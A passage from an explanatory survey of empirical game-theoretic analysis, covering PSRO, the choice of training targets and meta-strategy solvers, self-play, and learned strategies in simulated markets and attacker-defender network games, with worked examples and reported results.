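Both learned strategies beat the equilibrium they had trained against. None of the earlier versions came close to gaining against the final mixture, and a player switching from it to the best of them would have lost 66 points. The learned ticket rules also did well when Schvartzman and Wellman compared five strategies with identical flight and hotel settings. They redrew the payoffs 100,000 times to reflect sampling error, and the two learned strategies were the most common in equilibrium, although one using WhiteBear's rule appeared occasionally. Better hotel bidding therefore does not fully explain the learned strategies'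 success.

Either of two changes could explain the improvement since the failure in 2002. The new learner trained against a fixed equilibrium, and it also measured a ticket's value much more finely than the old one, which used only seven levels.

The final equilibrium is less certain than its estimated regret of 0.03 suggests. When the researchers redrew the payoffs 10,000 times, its average regret was about 32 points, more than the second learned strategy had gained. By the end, the team had played 203,481 games, which at nine minutes each is about three and a half years of play. They had evaluated fewer than 3 per cent of the profiles in the four-player version, but these included every single-player deviation from the final mixture.

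Schvartzman and Wellman expected a third round to gain little, but they did not run one. Gains of 62 and 20 in the first two rounds are weak evidence for that forecast, especially because neither learner could observe the current price of the ticket it was trading. The researchers suggest adding price features, and in the earlier double auction a new feature produced a gain after seven failures.

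## Choosing the opponents a new strategy trains against

In both of their trading studies, Schvartzman and Wellman trained each learner against an equilibrium of the current empirical game. They questioned that choice in a separate paper the same year, after finding situations where the best response to an equilibrium is a poor strategy to add, according to Wang, Ma and Wellman's *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2022). Deciding which strategy to add next became known as the *strategy exploration* problem. An analyst who uses reinforcement learning controls exploration mainly through the *training target*, the mix of other players' strategies that a new strategy trains against.

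### Four strategies in two orders

The earlier four-strategy example by Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman (2010) also shows how exploration can make steady progress and still go wrong. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively against any opponent, while strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1 to 4. In the table, the strategies are added in numerical order, and the last column gives the lowest full-game regret of any profile that uses only the strategies added so far.

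| Strategies included | Equilibrium | Regret of the equilibrium | Lowest regret available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both use 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | both use 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | both use 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | both use 4 | 0 | 0 |

If both players use strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the regret is $3p_1 + 4p_2 + 5p_3$, so without strategy 4 it is lowest when both always use strategy 1. If the strategies are added in the order 3, 2, 1, 4, the equilibrium's regret stays at 5 until strategy 4 is added, while the lowest regret possible with the strategies added so far falls from 5 to 4 to 3.

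Strategy 4 is the exact best response to each of these equilibria, so double oracle would finish after adding only that strategy. A learner that finds only modest improvements might add strategy 2 and then strategy 3. Each would gain exactly 1 over the equilibrium it trained against, while the gain available from strategy 4 would grow. Several successful training rounds in a row therefore don't show that the equilibrium is getting closer to an equilibrium of the full game.

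The last column is based on the *minimum-regret profile*. Its regret never rises when the strategy set grows, because every earlier profile is still available, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game. Wang, Ma and Wellman recommend this regret as a measure of a strategy set for these two reasons.

Jordan and co-authors tested several exploration rules on one game with a known solution and two large games estimated by simulation. Responding to the minimum-regret profile generally worked well, but adding some suboptimal responses at random often helped in the early stages. They also proposed looking for a set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own mixtures and adding the strategy that gains most by deviating from that set. This rule did well on all their measures.

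### PSRO step by step

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the training target into a part that the analyst can swap. Their algorithm, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Give each player an initial strategy set. Lanctot and colleagues start with a single strategy that picks actions at random.
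2. Simulate every combination of these strategies to fill in the payoff table.
3. Set each player's mixture to equal probabilities over its initial strategies.
4. For each player, train a new strategy over many episodes. Before each episode, draw one strategy for every other player from that player's mixture.
5. Add the trained strategies to the players' sets.
6. Simulate the combinations that are missing from the table.
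7. Calculate a new mixture for each player from the table, and return to step 4.

The rule in step 7 is the *meta-strategy solver*. If it returns a Nash equilibrium and step 4 returns exact best responses, the algorithm is double oracle in a two-player game. As listed, the algorithm has no stopping rule, and it adds each new strategy without checking whether a player would gain by switching to it. An analyst who wants evidence about regret has to measure that gain separately.

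Step 6 requires many more simulations as the number of players grows. If two players each have ten strategies and each adds another, there are 11² − 10² = 21 new combinations to simulate. With four players whose roles differ, there are 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641.

### Five rules for the training target

A symmetric zero-sum game from Wang, Ma and Wellman shows how the rules differ. It has three strategies, here called A, B and C. The table gives the payoff to the strategy in each row.

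| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to use B. Exploration starts with A, whose best response is C, so under every rule the strategy set is A and C after one round. Suppose the next training target uses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Against it, B earns $2 - 1.9p$ and C earns $3p$, so B is the best response when $p$ is below about 0.41. Two players using the same mixture earn zero on average, so the best response's payoff against the mixture equals the mixture's regret.

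| Meta-strategy solver | Probability of A | Probability of C | Best response | Regret of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1 | B | 2.00 |
| Latest strategy only | 0 | 1 | B | 2.00 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | C | 1.50 |
| Projected replicator dynamics, γ = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | B | 1.62 |
| Minimum-regret profile | 0.41 | 0.59 | B and C tie | 1.22 |

Training against the **latest strategy only** saves computation because it doesn't need the payoff table. But in rock-paper-scissors, it cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. In *self-play*, a closely related method, the learner plays against the current version of itself, so its opponent also changes during training.

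The **uniform** rule ignores the payoffs and gives every strategy found so far the same probability, so PSRO becomes *fictitious play*, a method from 1951. In the example, the rule wastes a round because the best response to an even mix of A and C is C, which is already in the set. Fictitious play then counts C twice, lowering A's probability to one-third, and finds B in the next round. In two-player zero-sum games, the uniform mixture approaches an equilibrium if the responses are exact, but this can take many rounds.

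Lanctot and colleagues had two objections to training a new strategy against a Nash equilibrium. In games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players, the new strategy may work well against only one of several equilibria. In zero-sum games, it isn't trained for situations that never arise in equilibrium play.

Their alternative, **projected replicator dynamics**, uses the replicator rule described earlier but gives each of the $n$ strategies a minimum probability of $\gamma/n$. If a step takes any strategy below that minimum, the solver moves to the nearest mixture in which every strategy meets it. In the example, A loses to C and would disappear under the ordinary rule, but the minimum keeps its probability at 0.2.

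Finding the **minimum-regret profile** requires information from outside the table, because calculating a profile's regret means finding best responses to it in the full game. In two-player zero-sum games, at least one best response to the minimum-regret profile is outside the set unless the profile's regret is already zero. If all of them were inside, a small shift towards the restricted game's equilibrium would lower the regret. A learner may still return a best response that is already in the set. In the example, the profile lies exactly where the best response changes from C to B, so both are best responses there, and a learner that returned C would add nothing.

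Finding this profile can take a very large number of best responses, each of which may be a full training run. Wang, Ma and Wellman suggest replacing the regret with an upper limit that needs only the best response to each pure strategy:

$$\max_{d} \sum_{s} \sigma_{-i}(s)\,u_i(d,s) \;\le\; \sum_{s} \sigma_{-i}(s)\,\max_{d} u_i(d,s).$$

The right-hand side is calculated as if the deviating player could see which strategy it faces before responding, so the limit can be far too high. Against the minimum-regret profile in the example, the limit is 0.41 × 3 + 0.59 × 2 = 2.41, nearly twice the true value of 1.22. The limit is lowest for the mixture that always uses C.

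### Learners that fit their training partners

The main evidence in 2017 that the choice of opponents matters came from games with simple graphics. In one of these, laser tag, two agents with a limited view move around a small map, and each scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together, repeated the training from different random starts, and then had agents from separate runs play each other.

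On a map where the agents could see almost everything, pairs that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points per episode, while pairs from separate runs scored 20.0, or 34 per cent less. On a map where they could see less, the same change of partner reduced the score from 20.2 to 5.7, or by 72 per cent. The training runs differed only in their random numbers, so the lower scores show that each agent had adapted to the behaviour of its training partner.

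The loss was much smaller in two other games, at 0.3 per cent when the agents collected apples and 2.2 per cent when both had to reach a destination, presumably because neither task required much coordination.

Lanctot and colleagues then trained agents with a parallel version of PSRO. It fixes the number of strategies, or levels, in advance and trains all of them at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. With ten levels, the loss on the two laser-tag maps fell to 5.5 and 15.0 per cent. Pairs from the same run scored only slightly lower, with 28.2 instead of 30.4 on the first map and 18.7 instead of 20.2 on the second. On the second map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, while five levels did nearly as well as ten.

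When the agents used only their top-level strategy instead of the whole mixture, the loss rose to 14.7 per cent on the first map but fell to 11.8 per cent on the second. Most of the improvement remained, so it came from training against varied opponents rather than from randomising between strategies.

Variety was less clearly an advantage in Leduc poker. PSRO became hard to exploit sooner than *neural fictitious self-play*, a version of fictitious play with neural networks, but neural fictitious self-play was less exploitable in the end. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO picks one strategy before each game and keeps to it, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns an average strategy that can randomise accurately at decisions late in the game. PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed, weaker opponents.

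The best amount of variety also depended on the goal. Among the values tested for the parallel version, $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability, while $\gamma = 0.1$ was best for winning against a fixed opponent. An analyst who wants a low-regret profile should therefore be wary of choosing a solver by its win rate.

### Comparing strategy sets with the same solver

PSRO uses a solver to choose training targets. Researchers also need a solver to evaluate the results, because regret is defined for a strategy profile rather than a set of strategies. Many studies used the same solver for both purposes. For example, they evaluated double oracle by the regret of its Nash equilibria and fictitious play by the regret of its uniform mixtures. Wang, Ma and Wellman found this practice in the original PSRO paper and in OpenSpiel, a widely used software library for research on games.

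The game with strategies A, B and C shows why this misleads. The table gives the regret of each player.

| Round | Set with Nash targets | Set with uniform targets | Nash run, Nash regret | Uniform run, uniform regret | Uniform run, Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | A, C | A, C | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, C | 0 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 | 1.03 | 0 |

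In round 2, the usual comparison is between regrets of 2.00 and 1.50, so fictitious play appears to be ahead even though both runs have found the same strategies. In round 3, its regret falls again without any new strategy, only because C now counts twice. In round 4, fictitious play appears to be far from an equilibrium that its strategy set already contains. If we use the Nash equilibrium to evaluate both runs, their regrets are equal whenever their strategy sets are equal.

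Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore require one solver for all the strategy sets in a comparison, regardless of how each set was produced. The rule doesn't apply to comparisons of complete methods, including the mixture each would play. But EGTA uses exploration to build a game model, which an analyst can then solve by any method.

The same error appeared in larger games. In a random zero-sum game with 100 strategies per player, fictitious play seemed to lead for the first thirty rounds, but only because it was evaluated with a different solver. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than double oracle when each method was evaluated with its own solver. When both were evaluated with Nash equilibria, they performed about the same.

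Using one solver is not enough if that solver is poor. The uniform regret of double oracle in Leduc poker rose over much of the run, as though new strategies were making the set worse. Wang, Ma and Wellman suspect that many of the later strategies exploit one weakness in the current equilibrium but otherwise play poker badly. Such a strategy belongs in the set because it rules out a bad equilibrium, but a uniform mixture gives it as much weight as any other strategy, even if nobody should ever use it.

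They suggest trying several solvers on all the runs and using whichever gives the lowest total regret, since that comes closest to the minimum-regret profile. In Leduc poker, the solver with the lowest total regret was projected replicator dynamics. When it was used to evaluate the runs, the two methods improved at similar rates early on, and then projected replicator dynamics kept a small lead. The original comparison had ranked the two methods correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference.

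Nash equilibria can also have much higher regret than the best profile in a strategy set. Wang, Ma and Wellman drew small strategy sets from a random game with 200 strategies and compared the equilibrium's regret with the lowest available. The two were close in one set of three strategies, at 242 and 232, but in one set of nine they were 420 and 17.

All these comparisons used exact best responses. When those are infeasible to compute, researchers often pool the strategies from every run and measure regret using only deviations to strategies in the pool. This gives a lower bound on true regret, and the error can differ between methods. In one of the poker tests, fictitious play had the higher true regret but the lower regret within the pool. This can happen when one method produces strategies that exploit the other's profiles, but the other produces none that exploit the first's. The pool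 then reveals more of the second method's regret than of the first's. Which method benefits depends on the strategies in the pool.

### Choosing strategies by what they do for the set

The Nash, uniform, latest-only and replicator rules use no payoffs beyond those already in the table. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that for any such rule, starting strategy and number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.

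The original solver can be slow even on games that another solver would finish quickly. For any odd number $S$ up to $N$, the bad case can have an equilibrium in which each player uses $S$ strategies, while another solver would reach equilibrium within $\min(S + 2, N - 1)$ rounds. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium in which each player uses only one, the original solver needs at least 99 rounds and the other at most three. But the other solver needs payoffs from the full game, which the analyst doesn't have. The proof also builds the bad game around a particular solver, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur in markets or computer networks.

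Global PSRO spends more training to get some of that missing information. In each round it does the following:

1. Choose several different training targets, using several solvers.
2. Train a response to each target.
3. For each response, estimate what the lowest regret available in the set would be if that response joined it.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the best response found while making that estimate.

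In the example with A and C, training against a target with $p = 0.5$ produces C, and training against one with $p = 0.2$ produces B. Adding C again would leave the lowest regret at 1.22, while adding B would reduce it to zero, so the method adds B. Several targets help because the best response usually stays the same across a region of mixtures. This example has only two regions, one on each side of $p = 0.41$, so one target in each is enough.

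In several two-player zero-sum games, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods with the same amount of simulation, and needed significantly fewer additions. Step 3 is a weak point because it relies on learned best responses. If a learner misses a way to exploit one of the candidate sets, that set looks better than it is and may be selected as a result. The method includes a correction that makes the selection less sensitive to such errors, but its guarantee of reaching an equilibrium still assumes exact best responses.

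Another approach keeps more detail about the game than PSRO's table, which records the average payoff of whole strategies and loses the order of moves. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) stores the empirical game as a simplified tree of moves. A solver can then require *subgame perfection*, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that normal play never reaches. This excludes empty threats, such as a bargainer's threat to refuse any offer below 90 per cent. In games that included bargaining with alternating offers, the method approached equilibrium faster when new strategies trained against subgame-perfect equilibria than when they trained against ordinary Nash equilibria.

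### How much weight a new strategy gets

Many implementations of PSRO adjust the mixture a little after every round of play instead of solving the restricted game from scratch each round. They therefore need a rule for changing the mixture when a new strategy is added. A standard method for the adjustments is *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies a strategy's weight by $e^{\eta u}$ after it earns a payoff of $u$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Online double oracle resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a strategy, which discards what it had learned about the old ones.

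*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) instead gives the newcomer the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. This requires no replay of earlier rounds. The total payoff of strategy $s$ over $\tau$ rounds is $\tau$ times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture $\bar\sigma$, so its weight is

$$w(s) = e^{\eta \tau u(s, \bar\sigma)}.$$

Suppose two existing strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and the formula gives a new strategy a weight of 3. Their probabilities become one-third, one-sixth and one-half. A reset would give each strategy a probability of one-third, so the first would no longer be more likely to be chosen than the second.

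The upper bound on exploitability within the discovered sets shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{k/T}$, where $k$ is the number of strategies in the larger final set and $T$ is the number of rounds of learning. For online double oracle, the rate is $\sqrt{k \ln k/T}$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$ is 2.2 with 130 strategies, about the number in the Leduc poker tests. The faster rate requires that new strategies not receive too much weight in the mixture when they are added. The bound covers only strategies already found, so the possible gain from switching to a strategy outside the sets is a separate error.

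Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki followed the same-solver rule when they compared the strategies each method had found. For every method, they computed an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies and measured its exploitability. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, exploitability fell to about zero after about 20 best-response queries with their method, compared with 55 with online double oracle.

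Virtual Double Oracle did worse with the kind of responses that reinforcement learning provides. In one test, each decision in a best response had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a random action, and the other test used the exact responses to ten sampled opponents described earlier. With these responses, the mixtures it played on Leduc poker and a small version of the card game Goofspiel were more exploitable than those of online double oracle, probably because the formula gives too much weight to results from early, poor strategies.

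Dividing the exponent by a constant fixed this problem by making the weights more even, but the best constant varied between games, and the researchers picked it after seeing the results. The formula without the constant is therefore a risky default for an analyst who trains strategies with reinforcement learning.

### The case for plain self-play

For two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, Rudolph and colleagues challenge the assumption behind all these methods that simple self-play isn't good enough. The usual objection is that self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and may end with a strategy that a well-chosen opponent always beats. They reply that policy-gradient methods such as PPO already contain a remedy, if the analyst sets it strongly enough.

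They explain this through a related method called magnetic mirror descent. At each decision, it replaces the current action probabilities $p_{\text{old}}$ with the probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,D(p, \rho) \;-\; \frac{D(p, p_{\text{old}})}{\eta},$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, often equal probabilities for all actions, and the third prevents large changes in a single step. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards equal probabilities damps the cycle. PPO has similar parts, including an *entropy bonus* that rewards randomness.

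In their tests, the best size for this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries were between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who used those defaults would have concluded that PPO fails in such games.

PSRO did badly in most of the comparison. The researchers gave every method ten million training steps in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. An exploitability of 1 means a perfect opponent always wins. Across 50 combinations of settings, PSRO's median exploitability was about 1 in all four board games, and only a tenth of the combinations got below 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. In two of these games, magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 and 0.20 on an approximate measure of exploitability.

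Training each response for longer did not help. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range from 125–8,000 games per response to 2,500–160,000, the cutoff for the best tenth of the combinations worsened to between 0.88 and 0.97. The total budget was fixed, so longer training presumably left room for fewer strategies.

Fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability of 0.19 after 512 rounds in one version of Hex, so training error does not explain all of the exploitability. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts the strategy separately at every decision, had reached 0.001. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in another version of Hex, where the first player can always win without randomising. That game suits PSRO because a single good response can solve it.

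Self-play now has some theoretical support as well. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. The proof applies to a modified game that adds a reward for something like randomness, so the equilibrium differs somewhat from that of the original game. It also covers only the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last.

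Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only the original PSRO and none of its dozens of variants, and all the methods seemed to be still improving when training stopped. They also trained PSRO's responses with a deep Q-network, so the comparison with PPO partly reflects the difference in learning algorithms. Even so, an analyst who only wants one strong strategy for a two-player zero-sum game should probably try well-tuned self-play first.

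Most uses of EGTA need more than that. Wellman and colleagues stress that the method produces a game model that analysts can study with all the usual tools of game theory. With the payoff table, they can look for several equilibria, calculate how much a player would lose by deviating to each strategy, or remove a strategy and solve again. In the spoofing study, removing belief learning from one market left two quite different equilibria. A single self-play run would have reached at most one of them and given no sign that the other existed.

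The case for self-play also depends heavily on the game being two-player and zero-sum, which markets rarely are. In such a game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, and that payoff stays the same if the two players use strategies from different equilibria. Neither property holds in general. When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. The laser-tag agents lost points in much the same way when they met partners from other training runs. Low exploitability in zero-sum games doesn't show that better-tuned self-play would avoid this problem.

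Neither self-play nor PSRO solves the problem of choosing between equilibria. With a Nash solver, PSRO may keep exploring around whichever equilibrium the solver returns. An analyst can combine the two approaches by training strategies through self-play from several random starts, adding them all to the strategy set, and using the empirical game to find which are played in equilibrium.

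## How much learned strategies gain against equilibria of heuristics

If a learned strategy gains little against an equilibrium of heuristics, many rounds of PSRO may not be worth the computing time. The gains measured so far differ greatly between applications. In one simulated market, learning raised a trader's payoff by about 1 per cent, while in two network-defence games it continued to produce improvements for dozens of rounds.

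### Zero Intelligence traders with tuned settings

Many studies found that more elaborate strategies beat Zero Intelligence, the rule that asks for a random surplus. Wright and Wellman objected that these studies compared each new strategy with a single untuned setting of Zero Intelligence, which may have been too weak a baseline. They measured how much a learned strategy gains when all the other traders use an equilibrium of well-chosen settings.

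They began with ten settings that suited their market and covered a wide range. Traders using one setting demanded a surplus between 90 and 110, those using another demanded 380 to 420, and those using the most demanding setting held out for 950 to 1,050. From these settings they formed 101 strategy sets: each setting alone, 30 random sets each of two, five and eight settings, and the full ten. The sets produced only 20 distinct equilibria, and in ten of these everyone used the same setting.

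Wright and Wellman trained a Q-learner against each equilibrium and also tested a switch to each of the ten fixed settings. The Q-learner beat all 20 equilibria, by at least 3.0. Its average gain fell as the sets grew, to 4.4 for sets of eight and 4.7 for the full ten, where traders earned about 462.

The small rise from 4.4 to 4.7 probably means nothing, because the full set had only two equilibria to average over. In one, everyone asked for 380 to 420 and accepted any standing offer worth at least half of that. The learned strategy earned 468.1 there instead of 461.8, a gain of 6.3. For the average to be 4.7, the gain against the other equilibrium must have been about 3.1.

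Larger sets did better mainly because they were more likely to include the right settings. A random set of two has a 20 per cent chance of including the setting that everyone used in that equilibrium, compared with 50 per cent for a set of five and 80 per cent for a set of eight. An analyst who chose two good settings could therefore do as well as one who chose eight at random. The drop in regret from sets of two to sets of five was highly significant in Wright and Wellman's tests, but these counted an equilibrium once for every set it came from, so they included the same few training runs many times. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests.

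Some of a learned strategy's gain may come from a fixed setting that the set lacked. Let $h^*$ be the best of the ten settings against the equilibrium $\sigma$, and $\hat d$ the learned strategy. Then

$$u_i(\hat d,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{u_i(h^*,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)}_{\text{better tuning}} + \underbrace{u_i(\hat d,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(h^*,\sigma_{-i})}_{\text{reacting to the market}}.$$

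The first part shrank towards zero as the sets grew. The second showed no clear trend, averaging between 3.0 and 4.4 for each set size and about 3.5 overall. Tuning a Zero Intelligence trader therefore removed most of the regret in poorly chosen sets, but could not make up for the trader's inability to react.

### What the learned traders reacted to

Wright later examined ten strategies that he had trained against the equilibrium in which every trader asks for 380 to 420. Traders using these strategies asked for 379 on average, compared with 400 for the other traders. They asked for less than the others on 56 per cent of their arrivals and for more on 25 per cent.

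A simple decision tree roughly describes the pattern. The learned trader usually asks for less than the others, giving up a little profit to trade more often. It holds out for more when the best standing offer is very profitable or recent prices have been high compared with its own valuation. A slightly larger tree still misclassified about a third of the decisions, so the strategies contain more detail than this.

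The learner had little to discover in this market. Each trader already knows the security's underlying value and how that value tends to move. It cannot see the other traders' valuations, holdings or settings, or the orders behind the best bid and ask, but this information is useful only if it helps predict what orders the others will place next. Zero Intelligence traders choose at random how much surplus to demand and remember nothing, so their past behaviour is little help in predicting their next orders.

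The measured gains are only lower bounds on regret. Wright and Wellman trained once against each equilibrium, and their learner had to pick one of the same ten settings each time. Wright tried dividing each feature into as many as nine ranges, but three worked best. A neural network doesn't need these ranges, and Wright thought deep learning might gain meaningfully more, though he expected little benefit from memory when the opponents have none.

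### Deep learning in similar markets

*A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network with memory to trade against 24 Zero Intelligence traders. The network's inputs are the underlying value, the best bid and ask, the time left, and its holdings and private values. It chooses one of 21 levels of surplus and one of 21 thresholds for accepting a standing offer. Training took three million simulated games in each of three markets.

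| Market | Average arrivals per trader | Profit with Zero Intelligence | Profit with the learned strategy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 106 | 114 | 8% |
| B | 10 | 152 | 170 | 12% |
| C | 24 | 1,259 | 1,402 | 11% |

The gain is 11 per cent in market C and 1 per cent in Wright and Wellman's market, but the difference isn't a clean measure of how much their learner missed. Although the two markets have the same length, arrival rate and variability of values, market C has 25 traders instead of 16 and no market maker, and its Zero Intelligence traders earn nearly three times as much.

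Mascioli and colleagues also took their Zero Intelligence settings from earlier studies and did not test other fixed settings against them, so some of the gain may come from better tuning. If another fixed setting would have earned 100 of the 143 extra points in market C, reacting to the market would account for only 43. Running the ten-setting test in this simulator would show how much of the gain comes from tuning and how much from reacting to the market.

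Traders in market A arrive only once per game on average, so they rarely have anything to remember. The 8 per cent gain there must come mostly from using current information well or from better tuning.

In market C, Mascioli and colleagues then used PSRO for two traders, while the other 23 kept their Zero Intelligence settings. Zero Intelligence dropped out of the two traders' equilibrium as soon as the first learned strategy was available. Further training gained them almost nothing after a few rounds, perhaps partly because the two traders made up only 8 per cent of the market and had little effect on each other. The other 23 could not choose new settings, so the experiment doesn't show what an equilibrium of the whole market would look like.

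More recent work has trained trading strategies on much more data, but usually without an equilibrium to compare them with. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) used PPO to train two agents, one executing a large order and the other making markets, on a year of data containing 400 million orders. Both learned to outperform standard benchmarks. This is useful evidence of trading skill, but it doesn't measure regret, because the benchmark strategies were not in equilibrium with each other.

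### Attackers and defenders on a network

Heuristics did much worse in the network-defence games in Wright's thesis. In these games, each node of a graph is a capability that the attacker could gain, such as logging in to a server, and each edge is an exploit that leads from one capability to another. The attacker gains points for every goal node it holds at each of ten time steps and loses points for its attacks. The defender loses points for each node it protects and whenever the attacker holds a goal node. It cannot see which nodes the attacker holds and receives only alerts, which are sometimes false or missing.

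The heuristics came from *Multi-Stage Attack Graph Security Games* (Nguyen, Wright and colleagues, 2017). Wright used 8 settings for the attacker and 50 for the defender. The more elaborate attackers either work backwards from the goals to estimate each node's value, or simulate random routes to the goals. The more elaborate defenders estimate which nodes the attacker holds by assuming that the attacker uses one of those two rules. A learned attacker follows neither rule, so it can make these estimates unreliable.

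A defender protecting 29 nodes can choose from 2<sup>29</sup> combinations of nodes at each step. That is more than 500 million, too many for a neural network to score separately, so Wright trained a deep Q-network to add one node at a time until it selected a stop action. Once the set contained at least one node, the program also ended the selection at random a tenth of the time, which encouraged the learner to pick the most valuable nodes first. For much larger networks, Lanier and Vorobeychik's *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* trains a separate component to select a few devices and then searches for actions only on those.

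Wright studied a layered graph with 29 nodes and a random graph with 30. In one run on the random graph, the first learned attacker gained 73 points over the equilibrium of heuristics. For comparison, holding a goal worth 15 for the whole game would earn at most about 98. This run ended after round 23, when neither side could find an improvement. Of the ten runs on the two graphs, nine ended after 21 to 70 rounds, and the tenth was still going after 82.

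Most rounds brought small gains, but large ones occasionally came even late in a run. A large gain for one side often seemed to lead the other to learn a counter and make a large gain itself within a few rounds. The equilibria shifted towards learned strategies, though a few of the elaborate heuristics still had some probability in the later ones.

The network learners' larger gains are unsurprising. They could choose combinations of nodes that no heuristic would have chosen, and each faced a single opponent whose weaknesses it could exploit fully. The market learner was one of 16 traders and could only switch between the settings its rivals used. The numbers of rounds are not comparable because Wright and Wellman never added a learned trader to the strategy set and trained again.

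### Training with earlier opponents in mind

Wright noticed that in these games a strategy might have a high probability in one round's equilibrium, disappear from the next and return later. A new strategy trained only against the current equilibrium could therefore be weak against strategies that would soon return.

His solution was *history-aware* training, which he, Wang and Wellman also published in 2019 as *Iterated Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*. It replaces the training step of double oracle with four steps:

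1. Train a network against the opponent's current equilibrium strategy for 700,000 steps, or a million for the defender on the random graph.
2. Continue training for 400,000 steps against a mixture of the opponent's current and earlier equilibrium strategies.
3. Save the network at the end of step 1 and at three points during step 2.
4. Discard any version that does not beat the current equilibrium, and keep the best of the rest.

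In the mixture, each equilibrium has 0.7 times the weight of the one after it. If $\sigma_0, \dots, \sigma_{t-1}$ are the opponent's equilibrium strategies so far, the mixture is

$$\bar\sigma = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} 0.7^{k}\,\sigma_{t-1-k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} 0.7^{k}}.$$

With three equilibria, the weights are 46 per cent for the current one, 32 per cent for the previous one and 22 per cent for the oldest.

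Wright chose between the saved versions by weighting the payoff against the current equilibrium by 2/7 and the payoff against the mixture by 5/7. Because the mixture also includes the current equilibrium, the current equilibrium accounts for about half of the total score after many rounds. In this invented example, the player's current equilibrium payoff is 20.

| Saved version | Payoff against the current equilibrium | Payoff against the mixture | Score |
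|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 19 | 30 | 26.9 |

Version 3 has the highest score but earns less than 20 against the current equilibrium, so the method rejects it and keeps version 2. Double oracle would have selected version 1. Version 2 gains 2, compared with 6 for version 1, so it gives a smaller lower bound on the current equilibrium's regret, but it is likely to remain useful for longer.

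To compare the methods, Wright pooled the strategies from all the runs on each graph and solved the combined game. He then measured how much a player would lose by switching from its equilibrium strategy to each learned one. The average loss was roughly a quarter to a half lower for strategies from history-aware training. When he matched the final mixtures from the two methods against each other, the history-aware run won all eight payoff comparisons in three of ten pairings, and neither run was clearly stronger in the other seven.

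History-aware training also had more steps and a choice of four saved networks, so earlier opponents may not explain all of the improvement. Wright checked both possibilities using data from the ordinary runs. The last tenth of training added only 3.6 points on the layered graph and 0.5 on the random one. Stopping each ordinary run at its best point would have added about 8.7 and 3.4 points, and these figures are probably too high because they come from taking the best of several noisy estimates. The earlier opponents therefore probably helped, but Wright did not have the computing time to test each change separately.

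An ordinary round took between 21 and 32 hours, and a run of 20 to 30 rounds would take 25 to 40 days. A history-aware run would take about 30 per cent longer.

### Low regret and market outcomes

Wright and Wellman conclude that tuned Zero Intelligence traders are a reasonable choice for studying market outcomes. Their results support this conclusion with respect to a trader's incentive to deviate, but give weaker support for inferences about prices and welfare.

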